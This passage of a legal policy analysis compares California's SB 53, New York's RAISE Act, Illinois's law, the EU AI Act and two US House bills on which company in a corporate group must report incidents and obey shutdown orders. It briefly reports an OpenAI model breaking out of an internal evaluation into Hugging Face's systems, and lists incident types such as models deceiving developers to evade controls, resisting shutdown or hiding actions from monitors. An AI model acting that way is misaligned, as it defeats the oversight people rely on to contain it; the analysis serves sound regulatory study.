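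SB 53 defines affiliates by control, whether direct or through intermediaries, but does not define control. It uses the term only to identify a "large frontier developer", one whose gross revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The law firm Steptoe, in *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, thinks affiliates could include major investors, though that would depend on whether the investor has control. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no revenue and no controlling owner would not qualify as a large frontier developer.

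Affiliates have no duties of their own under SB 53. Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If lives are in imminent danger, it must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. A large developer must also publish a safety framework, comply with it, and regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. Only a large developer faces the law's civil penalty, so a smaller one that concealed an incident would break the law without risking that fine.

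The law defines an incident narrowly. A company must report the theft of a frontier model's weights only if the theft results in death, injury or harm on the scale the law calls catastrophic, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. Much the same limits apply to loss of control over a model. The only category that doesn't require harm covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts to consider adding loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026).

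The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in March 2026, copies most of these definitions, including the test for a frontier developer, the definition of affiliate and the two thresholds. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe so. Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises New York's banks. The department closed Signature Bank over a weekend in March 2023, but the RAISE Act gives it no comparable power over an AI developer.

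The RAISE Act requires a large frontier developer to file a disclosure statement before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York. The statement must give the developer's identity, every name it trades under and its main owners. The developer must renew it every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes. The office will publish a list of companies that have filed, which should reveal some of the legal names that developers have not had to publish until now.

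The ownership rules are less useful for listed companies, which must name only holders of 50% or more. Anthropic's founders' company may own a far smaller share of the business than its share of the votes, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust might not appear in the filing at all. The Act also does not let the office refuse a filing on safety grounds, so the filing is not a licence in the usual sense. The specific penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day plus any fees owed.

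Illinois became the third state to legislate when its governor signed the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Act defines an affiliate in the same words as the other two laws. MeriTalk SLG, a trade publication, confirms that affiliates count towards the $500 million. Illinois adds a yearly audit. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor and give it unredacted versions of the documents it has published, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. An auditor could notice a shrinking security team long before an incident, but the audit covers compliance with the framework, not whether the company is in danger of failing.

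| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 2028 |
| Who is a developer | A person who has trained or begun to train a frontier model | The same | Closely follows the other two |
| Computing threshold | More than 10^26 operations | The same | The same |
| Revenue threshold for heavier duties | More than $500 million, with affiliates | The same | The same |
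| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

None of the three laws lets an agency order a developer to stop training, restore a security team or replace a director. In California and New York the attorney general can sue for penalties, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the same kind of enforcement in Illinois. A $1 million fine is tiny for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. The laws define who counts as the training company and require it to report some incidents, but regulators can do little with the reports.

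California may go further. On 18 November 2026 Newsom released recommendations from the expert group, including one that would let state officials order an immediate shutdown of a dangerous system. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that the power would apply when a company refuses to contain the system. The group also recommends shortening the reporting deadline to 48 hours and allowing limits on the use of AI to design AI. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) adds that independent checks would cover training, development and deployment. If legislators add the shutdown power to SB 53 without changing its definitions, the power will probably depend on whether the training company refuses. It is unclear whether it would also apply if a parent refused to pay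 for containment or a data-centre company refused to switch off the machines.

### The operator of a nuclear installation

Nuclear law has long concentrated responsibility in one company. The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety assigns prime responsibility for an installation's safety to the holder of its licence. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses a reactor's operator and can modify, suspend or revoke the licence, with immediate effect if safety requires it. The Commission therefore judges the operator's own ability to run the plant safely, but it must also consent in writing before a new owner takes control of the operator, including by buying its parent.

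Liability follows a similar pattern. The Vienna Convention of 1963 makes the operator liable for nuclear damage without proof of fault and generally bars claims against anyone else, including the company that supplied the reactor. Under this arrangement, which lawyers call channelling, victims know whom to sue, and the operator must carry insurance or other financial security. The RAISE Act does nearly the opposite by preserving a large developer's right to argue that another person was responsible for the harm.

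Channelling does not guarantee that the operator can pay. Japanese law made TEPCO, the plant's operator, solely liable for the 2011 Fukushima accident and protected its reactor suppliers, including General Electric. The claims were far more than TEPCO could afford, so the government created a body to fund the compensation, and in 2012 that body took majority control of the company. Much smaller claims would exceed what a training subsidiary with few assets could pay.

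The comparison with AI is weaker in other ways. A reactor stays where it is and inspectors can count its fuel, but a thief can copy model weights without removing the original, and suspending the training company's licence would not disable the copy. Nuclear operators also need permission before they start, while a developer in California can begin a training run without it.

A more serious difficulty for this position is that the operator of a reactor is usually not the company that designed it. The company that trains a model resembles the designer, and whoever runs the model for customers resembles the operator. During training and internal testing, the same company fills both roles, so nuclear law supports holding it responsible for an incident like the one at Hugging Face. Once another company runs the model on its own computers, nuclear law supports holding that other company responsible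 instead.

### When several companies share the training

Training may now be split between companies. Grok 4.5 was a joint launch with Cursor, and many companies build products by further training someone else's open-weight model. Suppose company A pretrains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, company B fine-tunes it with 4 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, and company C rents computers to both. Training the finished model took 1.2 × 10^26 operations in total, which is above the threshold.

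It is unclear whether SB 53 would treat any of the three as a frontier developer. The definition depends on whether "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing. Under a narrow reading, only a company's own computing counts, and neither A nor B meets the threshold, so there would be a frontier model without a frontier developer. A broader reading would add A's original run to B's total, because the law includes the original run when a developer modifies an existing model. B would then be covered, but a student who fine-tunes an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations might be covered too. Legislators probably did not intend this, since the law's findings include a wish to avoid burdening smaller companies.

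The result under SB 53 would be the same if A and B were sister companies, because the law would count their revenues together but has no similar rule for their computing. A group could therefore split a run between two subsidiaries and argue that neither had crossed the threshold. New York's RAISE Act handles this better because its definition of a person includes a "group of persons acting in concert". A and B could together be one frontier developer if they had planned the work jointly, but not if A had published its weights and never dealt with B.

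Company C may be able to stop the training run fastest, by cutting off the power, but it is the easiest company to leave out because it doesn't train the model. According to LegiPlex's summary, SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have required operators of large computing clusters to assess what certain customers intended to do. SB 53 does not require this.

SB 1047 also had a rule for fine-tuning, which AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* sets out. A company that fine-tuned a covered model became responsible for the result if the work cost more than $10 million and passed a separate computing threshold, initially 3 × 10^25 operations. That threshold would have excluded the student but not B. But A's model was not covered, so the bill would have missed B as well.

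The later stages of training can matter most for safety. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), discusses pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. According to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议*, a Chinese news report by IT之家 on Kaplan's post, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, but o1 scored 142.5 on an index of general capability and GPT-4o scored 127. Reinforcement learning probably accounts for much of the difference. In a divided project, B could therefore add the ability to hack without any change to A's part of the work.

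Defenders can borrow an answer from nuclear law. Under the Vienna Convention, an operator that ships nuclear material generally remains liable until another operator assumes liability under a written contract or takes charge of the material. If several operators cause damage and their shares of it can't reasonably be separated, each is liable for all of it. An AI law could keep A responsible for the weights until B accepted responsibility in writing, and hold both responsible where their contributions were inseparable. This would work for private transfers, but it would be harsh on companies that publish their weights, because they could never pass the responsibility on.

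### Frontier models below the threshold

Computing thresholds may also miss models that one company trains from start to finish. Kaplan disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations, and many used considerably fewer. The figure covers both pretraining and reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, and SB 53 counts both.

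Anthropic itself probably remains a frontier developer. Kaplan's statement is about most models, not all, and Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the LessWrong post, guesses that the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, used more compute. SB 53 covers a company that has even one model above the threshold, but its duties mostly apply to particular models. A developer must publish a transparency report for a new frontier model and report incidents involving "its frontier models". For other models, SB 53 only encourages a report.

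If thieves stole the weights of a Claude model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations and people died as a result, SB 53 would not require Anthropic to report the incident, even though the company would be a frontier developer. The law would not cover a rival at all if it had trained only models of this size, even if it had $5 billion in revenue. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that reliance on the 10^26 threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. The narrow definition of an incident might have excluded it anyway.

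When SB 53 passed, the law firm Orrick, in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), expected more models to cross the threshold as computing grew. That may still happen, but better algorithms reduce the computing needed to train a model of a given capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that needed 10^26 operations when California enacted SB 53 in September 2025 would need only about 1.2 × 10^25 by December 2026, so a fixed threshold would exempt increasingly capable models.

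### Better thresholds

Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25 operations. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently. The change would cover many of the missing models, but only temporarily. At sixfold a year, efficiency improves tenfold in a little over 15 months, so by early 2027 the new threshold would be about as strict as the old one was when SB 53 became law.

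A threshold that a regulator can adjust would stay suitable for longer. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and recommend changes, taking into account how early a company can tell that it is covered and whether outsiders can check this. But only the legislature can adopt the changes, which makes the process slow for a technology that moves so quickly. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a developer by regulation, but legislators removed that power.

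Spending is another possible test. Before the 2026 amendment, the RAISE Act covered a company that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. Legislators replaced this with the revenue test to match California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A single run of 10^26 operations might cost about $140 million, assuming a chip that rents for $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. For a company with one big run, the old spending test was therefore about as hard to meet as the 10^26 threshold. It could have worked better for a company with several smaller runs, but only if the law had not also required a model above 10^26.

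A test based on total research spending, as Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, would be more durable, since a developer that trains more efficiently will often spend the savings on more experiments. But this test identifies the company that pays, and the training company may have spent very little if a parent buys the computing or an investor supplies it free. The law would therefore have to attribute the spending to the company that used the computers.

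OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested pretraining loss as a basis for common limits between developers. Kaplan's figures give legislators good reason not to replace computing power with loss alone. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than the more capable o3, so a limit based on loss would have caught GPT-4.5 first. In the divided project, such a limit would also cover only A, which did the pretraining, and leave out whatever B added.

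*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the expert report that preceded SB 53, gave computing power a more modest role, as an "initial filter" for finding companies that may deserve closer scrutiny. This is probably the best defence of the threshold. A law could use computing power to identify a frontier developer and then apply its duties to all of that developer's models, whatever their size, so that an incident with a smaller Claude model would count. The regulator could also have the power to designate a company that never crosses the threshold, based on evidence of what its models can do.

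Designation would also help when training is split between companies, since the regulator could name one company as responsible for each model and require the others to give that company the logs and access it needs. New York's disclosure statements could become the register of responsible companies, but a company currently files one only if it already considers itself a large frontier developer.

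## The case for the company that deploys the model

Harm from an AI model usually reaches the public through a product. Around the start of 2026, users of X used Grok to turn ordinary photographs of real people into sexual images. An early response was to limit image generation on X to paying subscribers, which the company running a service can do without changing the model. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments to the EU AI Act, has since banned AI systems that can readily make such images and lack reasonable safeguards. Its explanatory notes give examples of suitable safeguards. The company that trains the model is responsible for cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse, but whoever runs the service handles most of the others, including output filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection.

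If the deploying company fires the staff who watch for misuse, the public may be in danger even if the training company is well run. The deploying company is also easier to regulate, because it often has staff, a bank account and customers in the regulator's country. The regulator can inspect its offices, fine it or order it to suspend the service, and a local court can enforce the order without help from a parent company in California. For an open-weight model, the deploying company may be the only one a regulator can usefully give orders to. Once Meta had published the weights of Llama, other companies could run the model on their own servers, and an order to Meta would not have stopped them.

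The law and the bill closest to this position are the EU AI Act, which is in force, and the AI Kill Switch Act, which is in the US Congress. Both base a company's duties on whether it offers AI to others. Neither lets a regulator intervene because a deploying company's general condition is getting worse, so that part of the argument is an inference.

### Providers, deployers and the European market

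The EU AI Act uses "deployer" for a different kind of company. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a deployer as a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal activity. An employer that screens job applicants with a chatbot is one example. A company that sells access to a model is closer to a "provider", which develops a model or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark.

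A company must market a model to be its provider, but it need not have trained the model itself. In an example from the European Commission's (2025) guidelines, one company has another develop a model for it and then markets the model, and the company that markets it is the provider. If a subsidiary trained a model for its parent, and the parent sold it under its own name, the main duties would therefore fall on the parent.

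Duties under the EU AI Act would not necessarily fall on a local sales company. Anthropic Ireland, Limited signs contracts with European businesses, but Anthropic, PBC probably develops the models and supplies them under its own name, which would make the American company the provider. The Act has separate roles for companies that import or distribute a foreign product, but it defines both in terms of AI systems, not models. A regulator worried about a Claude model would therefore deal mainly with a company in San Francisco, through the representative that company must appoint in the EU. The Act supports the position less than it first appears to, because selling a model in Europe triggers the law, but the duties often fall on the company that trained it.

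The duties are tied to placing a model on the market because the Act is largely a product law. The EU can set conditions for selling a model in Europe much more easily than it can supervise a training run in Texas. The rule applies to providers in any country, so a developer can't escape it by moving its computers. The Commission counts a model as placed on the market when it first becomes available in the EU, whether through a download, a cloud service or a chatbot. It also counts internal use if a company relies on the model for a process essential to providing a product or service to others, or if the use affects the rights of people in the EU.

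A developer outside Europe can sometimes shift a model provider's duties to another company. Suppose a Californian developer supplies a model to a Canadian company, which builds it into an app and sells the app in France. The Commission would treat the developer as the model's provider unless the developer had clearly ruled out any use of the model in the EU. In that case, the Canadian company would become the provider and would have to document a model that it didn't train and might not be able to inspect. A group might try the same arrangement between a parent and a subsidiary, though the Commission would have good reason to doubt a ban on EU use that the parent let its own subsidiary ignore.

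### Changing another company's model

Under the Commission's test, a company also becomes a provider if it modifies someone else's model in a way that significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which is the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. As a rough guide, the modification must use more than a third of the computing used for the original. A company that can't find out the original figure can use a third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for others, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The threshold applies only to companies further down the chain. When a developer modifies its own model, the Commission treats the result as the same model, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025).

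In the earlier example, companies A and B split a training run. A used 8 × 10^25 operations for pretraining, and B used 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. B's position is clearer under the European guidelines than under California's law. B used half as much computing as A, so it would normally become a provider if it marketed the resulting model. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, so B would have all the duties that apply to such models, including notifying the Commission.

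If B had used only 2 × 10^25 operations, it would have fallen below the guide figure even if it had taught the model to hack. The Commission could still argue that the change was significant, because the figure is only indicative. It can also designate a model as posing systemic risk based on its capabilities, a power that California's regulators lack.

Different rules apply to AI systems, the finished products that companies build on models. If one company supplies a model and another sells a product based on it, each can have its own duties, as the law firm CMS explains in *General-purpose AI models*. A company that changes an ordinary system into a high-risk one may become that system's provider, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). Under the Omnibus, the original provider must then hand over technical documents, disclose known failure modes and give the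 new provider access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. This duty is a useful precedent because a deploying company often can't judge or repair a system without help from the company that built it.

### What the AI Office can order

The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, enforces the rules for model providers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine them, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Under the powers on the Commission's *Article 93* page, it can request that a provider comply with its duties, or reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. It can also request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

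The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems. Withdrawal prevents further supply, and recall also takes the system out of use for those who already have it. If the same meanings apply to models, neither measure requires the provider to delete the weights or stop training a successor. The provision on fines refers to the provider's turnover without mentioning its group, so the maximum fine for a subsidiary with few sales might be €15 million.

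For AI systems, the European Union's Omnibus extends the AI Office's competence to companies in the same group. The amended Article 75 makes the Office exclusively responsible for a system if the same provider developed both the system and its underlying model, or if the two developers belong to "the same undertaking". The Office also supervises deployers that belong to the provider's undertaking, while other deployers stay under national supervision. A separate rule makes the Office responsible for systems built into the largest online platforms. Exceptions include systems for critical infrastructure and some that banks or police forces provide.

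Suppose SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC develops the Grok model and an X company develops the chatbot that uses it. SpaceX controls both companies, so the AI Office could supervise the chatbot even though they are separate legal persons. The Omnibus doesn't define "undertaking", and neither does the Act's list of definitions. A court would probably start from the term's meaning in competition law.

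But Article 75 settles only which authority is in charge. It does not make trouble at a parent a reason to act against its subsidiary, and the AI Office must address its orders to "the operator concerned". Its inspectors can copy that operator's records, question its staff and seal its offices. They can enter only premises in the EU, which excludes a data centre in Memphis. The Office can add a daily penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the operator complies. If calculated on SpaceX's entire 2025 revenue, the penalty could reach about $2.6 million a day.

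The Omnibus also weakens the claim that a national regulator can act alone. If the Dutch authority for AI systems suspected that Grok was breaking the Act, it would have to ask the AI Office to investigate, and the Office could take up to four months to say whether it would act. The Dutch authority would keep its power over a Dutch company that built its own product on Grok, and other Dutch regulators could still enforce other laws, such as data protection law.

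### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July 2026. It would let the US Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to shut down an AI system. In late November the bill was still in committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the congressional term ended in early January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

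The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at prevailing American cloud prices. To be covered, a company must operate such a system, or a product that incorporates one, and offer the technology to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or similar means. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

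These tests cover some companies that California's law leaves out, because a company that has not trained a model can qualify by running a product built on someone else's. If Grok earned enough money, both SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC and X Corp. could be covered, since each offers it to users and the bill counts their revenue together. The Secretary could then order both companies to stop offering Grok. If an order named only the training company, Grok could keep running on X.

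The financial tests could have odd results. At the chip rental price assumed earlier, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 operations. If cloud prices halved, it would buy twice as many, and a model that hadn't changed might no longer be covered. If each new model also counts as a separate technology, one that went on sale in March 2027 would have earned nothing in 2026, so its operator might not be covered until January 2028, however popular the model became. The Secretary could correct both problems, because the bill requires yearly updates to its definitions.

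Under the bill, a covered company would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model running, cut off users' access to it and shut it down. It would also have to report a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. Covered incidents include a system resisting an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from a monitoring mechanism or pursuing a goal its developer or operator did not intend. They also include unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. If the Secretary determined that an incident had occurred, the Secretary could order a proportionate response, up to a complete shutdown. An appeal would not suspend the order, and defying the order could cost $20 million a day.

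The order would bind only "the covered entity at issue". The bill defines affiliates but uses the term only to add up revenue, so a parent or data-centre company that did not offer the system would not have to obey the order. The company that received the order would also have to preserve the model's weights, but a company that rents access to another developer's model may never have had them.

Under the bill, the Secretary can give an order only after an incident. S. 2938, a bill in the U.S. Senate, would allow earlier intervention by prohibiting anyone from deploying an advanced AI system in commerce without first meeting that bill's requirements for developers. Violators would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The government could then block a release before any harm occurred, but the developer could already have finished training the model.

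### Danger before release

The break-in at Hugging Face began during an internal OpenAI evaluation, with a model that OpenAI had not released. Broadband Breakfast points out that H.R. 9917 covers systems offered to others and excludes incidents during structured testing, including red-teaming, in which testers deliberately look for a system's flaws.

Both points are open to dispute. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the model had left that environment by the time it entered Hugging Face's systems. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. OpenAI offers other models to the public, so a court might treat it as a covered company even though the incident involved an unreleased one. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank,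 says that by most accounts the system did what its developers directed it to do. If so, OpenAI could also argue that the model did not pursue an unintended goal.

*AI ‘kill switch’ Bill floated by US House lawmakers*, in The Straits Times, reports that Lieu promoted the bill as a response to a model that had "gone rogue and escaped its guardrails". But the draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, which may explain why the testing exclusion fits the incident so badly. The exclusion is reasonable when a company provokes bad behaviour to study it, since an automatic duty to report every failed test might discourage testing, but it makes much less sense once the model has reached another company's computers.

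A laboratory without a product would escape the bill more easily than OpenAI. OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and the company announced then that its first product would be a safe superintelligence. Until a company like this sold something, it could train a model as dangerous as any of OpenAI's without falling under the bill.

The EU AI Act has a similar gap. Its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 operations, and it can learn this before training ends. That gives the AI Office early notice, but mainly of models intended for the European market. The Commission's rule on internal use might cover an unreleased model that a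 developer relies on to run its products. The rule would be harder to apply to a model that the developer is only testing, and the Commission accepts that its guidelines are not legally binding.

### Losing access to a market

Even when the law applies, an order to a deploying subsidiary can leave the weights and the training untouched. If the AI Office stopped a service in Europe, the parent could still sell it in the United States, use the model to build a successor, and keep the weights behind the same weak security. It could also replace the subsidiary. OpenAI moved its European users to an Irish company in 2024 and could presumably move them again, so a regulator's finding about the health of one sales company might soon be out of date.

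The location of the model's weights matters less when the harm comes from the service itself. If a chatbot is making illegal images, switching it off in France protects people there from new images made in France, even if the weights remain in Texas. Switching it off does much less to protect them if a thief copies the weights, or if the model breaks into other companies' systems from the developer's own computers.

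Defenders of the position can reply that a group will often change its conduct to avoid losing a large market. Italy provides some evidence for this. In March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later, after adding an age check, clearer privacy notices and a way for Europeans to object to the use of their data in training. It had no European subsidiary handling the service at the time, so the threat of losing access to customers mattered more than any local assets.

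Those changes were fairly cheap, though. In 2024 Meta continued to develop new Llama models that could process images but withheld them from companies based in the EU, because it considered European regulation unpredictable. Suppose a group earns $40 billion a year, $6 billion of it in Europe. It would probably pay for a $50 million security programme to keep its European customers. If the regulator instead demanded that it delay its next model by a year while its rivals carried on, the group might leave Europe for a time.

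Market pressure may also fail when a group is almost out of money. The group may be unable to pay for better security, and suspending its sales would leave it even less to spend on guarding the weights. A developer that uses its best model mainly for its own research has less to lose when a regulator closes a service. Market pressure also takes time to work, and a model that is breaking into other companies' computers may need to be stopped within minutes.

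## The case for a trigger in one company and an order that binds the group

An order to one company can leave the rest of its group free to carry on. If a regulator stops the training company, for example, a sister company with a copy of the weights can still run the model for customers. Under a combined approach, the regulator would look for the danger in the company where it arises, then bind everyone who could continue the dangerous activity. It would not have to show that the whole group was in poor condition or that each affiliate had done something wrong.

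American courts already do something similar when they issue injunctions. Under Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, an injunction binds the parties, their officers and employees, and anyone else who knows about it and works with them to defy it. A company ordered to stop selling a product therefore can't ask another company to sell it instead. But the rule doesn't mention affiliates, so a sister company acting independently may be free to continue.

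The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a developer's work on a dangerous model, and the order would also bind the developer's affiliates. California's SB 53 and the AI Kill Switch Act use affiliates only to add up revenue. The FRONTIER Act is still a bill, and its definition of an affiliate has a flaw that could weaken the whole approach, but it shows in some detail how a law could combine a trigger in one company with an order that binds the group.

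### Three tiers of developer

Much like SB 53, the bill defines a frontier developer as an entity that "has trained, or initiated the training of" a model using more than 10^26 operations. Two higher tiers depend on money, which the bill counts for the developer "together with its affiliates" over the previous 36 months. Each tier also carries the duties of the tiers beneath it. The duties below come from the *Section-by-Section Summary* by Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

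| Tier | Revenue, with affiliates | Spending on AI development, with affiliates | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No test | No test | Publish transparency reports and report safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework, undergo a yearly audit and register |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed outside organisation to assess its safety continuously |

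The revenue test counts revenue of every kind, including Alphabet's advertising revenue, while the spending test counts only money for developing, training, modifying, securing or evaluating AI. Suppose a training company earns nothing and spends $4 billion over 36 months. An affiliate spends $7 billion on computers for the training, and the parent earns $6 billion from other businesses. The training company alone would be in the lowest tier. Counted with its affiliates, it would have $6 billion in revenue and $11 billion in spending, which would put it in the highest tier.

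The bill does not specify how to treat payments within the group. If the training company pays a sister company $600 million for computing that costs the sister $500 million to provide, the group has spent $500 million, but adding the two companies' spending gives $1.1 billion, which would meet the spending test for the large tier. Consolidated accounts would cancel out the internal payment, so the bill should probably require them.

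A laboratory with no revenue and no affiliates would stay in the lowest tier however much it spent, because the higher tiers require both revenue and spending. The Secretary's emergency power would still apply to it, since it covers every frontier developer. But only very large developers are assessed by an outside organisation that must alert the Secretary within 72 hours if it decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Developers in the lower tiers mostly report on themselves, so the finances of a developer's affiliates can determine whether an independent organisation has to warn the Secretary.

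Because the bill starts with the company that trained the model, it also has the problems of computing thresholds. Officials could raise the 10^26 threshold by regulation but not lower it, and the Secretary's emergency power would not directly cover a dangerous model trained with less computing power.

The FRONTIER Act's wording may also leave a gap early in training. SB 53 covers a company that "intends to use" enough computing power, but the FRONTIER Act has no such words and defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" above the threshold. A developer halfway through its first large run could argue that no frontier model exists yet. A court might well disagree, because the phrase "initiated the training of" would then have little purpose.

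### Emergency orders

Section 8 of the U.S. House bill would let the Secretary suspend or restrict a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model. The Secretary would first have to find that the activity presents an imminent catastrophic risk, broadly a present or impending danger of mass casualties or at least $1 billion in damage. Because the power covers internal use, the Secretary could act before a model is released, which would be difficult under the AI Kill Switch Act.

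The finding must concern the frontier developer's own activity. Suppose SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC trains Grok and supplies it to X Corp., which then removes the filters that stop users from getting help with cyberattacks. X Corp. caused the danger, but it is not a frontier developer unless it has trained a frontier model itself. The Secretary would have to find that the LLC's deployment presented the risk. The bill defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, and the LLC could argue that a company in its own group is not a third party. The Secretary could reply, with good reason, that X's users are third parties and the LLC makes Grok available to them through X, but the argument could take time in an emergency.

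Poorly secured model weights raise a similar problem. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from how a developer stores a model, but section 8 does not list storage among the activities that the Secretary can suspend. If a data-centre affiliate held an unused copy of the weights on an insecure server, the Secretary might have no activity to suspend. But if the developer was still using the model, the Secretary could suspend that use until the group had secured every copy.

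The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. Before issuing it, the Secretary must give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too imminent. Once served, the developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must hold it and give a decision within 30 days of the request. The Secretary must show the developer the information behind the order and demonstrate that adequate evidence supports it. A hearing officer chosen by the Secretary may conduct the hearing.

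A provisional order lasts for 45 days or until seven days after a hearing decision, whichever comes first. If the Secretary serves one on 1 March and the developer asks for a hearing on 11 March, the decision is due by 10 April and the order lapses on 15 April. The bill allows a final order only while the provisional order is in force, so the Secretary may have only five days to make a full written finding and issue the final order. If the Secretary misses the deadline, a second provisional order against the same activity must rest on materially different facts.

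A final order lasts for 90 days, so one issued on 10 April would lapse on 9 July. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal requires a new finding. The developer can apply for earlier release and must receive an answer within 14 days. The Secretary must lift the order once the developer has met its conditions or the imminent risk has passed.

Except on constitutional claims, courts could not review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, so a provisional order that lapsed after 45 days might never reach a judge. Once there was a final order, a federal district court in Washington, D.C., would hear any challenge, and its decision could be appealed. The court could set the order aside if it was arbitrary or unlawful, but the order would stay in force during the case unless the court decided otherwise.

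Anyone bound by the order could face a civil penalty of up to $10 million for each day of violation. If a developer and a sister company both ignored an order for ten days, the maximum would be $200 million. Wilful violations could bring up to ten years in prison. The criminal offence also covers anyone who wilfully directs or induces a violation, so a parent company's executive could be prosecuted for wilfully telling a subsidiary to ignore the order.

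Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a developer's model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Any gap in the order's reach would matter more because another agency could not easily fill it.

### Whom an order binds

An emergency order would bind the developer, its affiliates, and the successors and assigns of all of them. A successor takes over a company's business, and an assign receives some of its property or rights. The order would also bind anyone else who knows of it and acts "in concert or participation" with one of these companies in the suspended activity. This last group is similar to the outsiders Rule 65 covers.

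In Grok's case, an order against SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC could reach X Corp., its Irish sister company and the company that owns the data centre, if the bill's definition of an affiliate includes them. The Secretary would not need to prove that any of them had behaved badly. Cursor was outside the group when Grok 4.5 launched, but an order suspending the model then would still have bound Cursor if it knew of the order and kept working on the model with SpaceX's companies.

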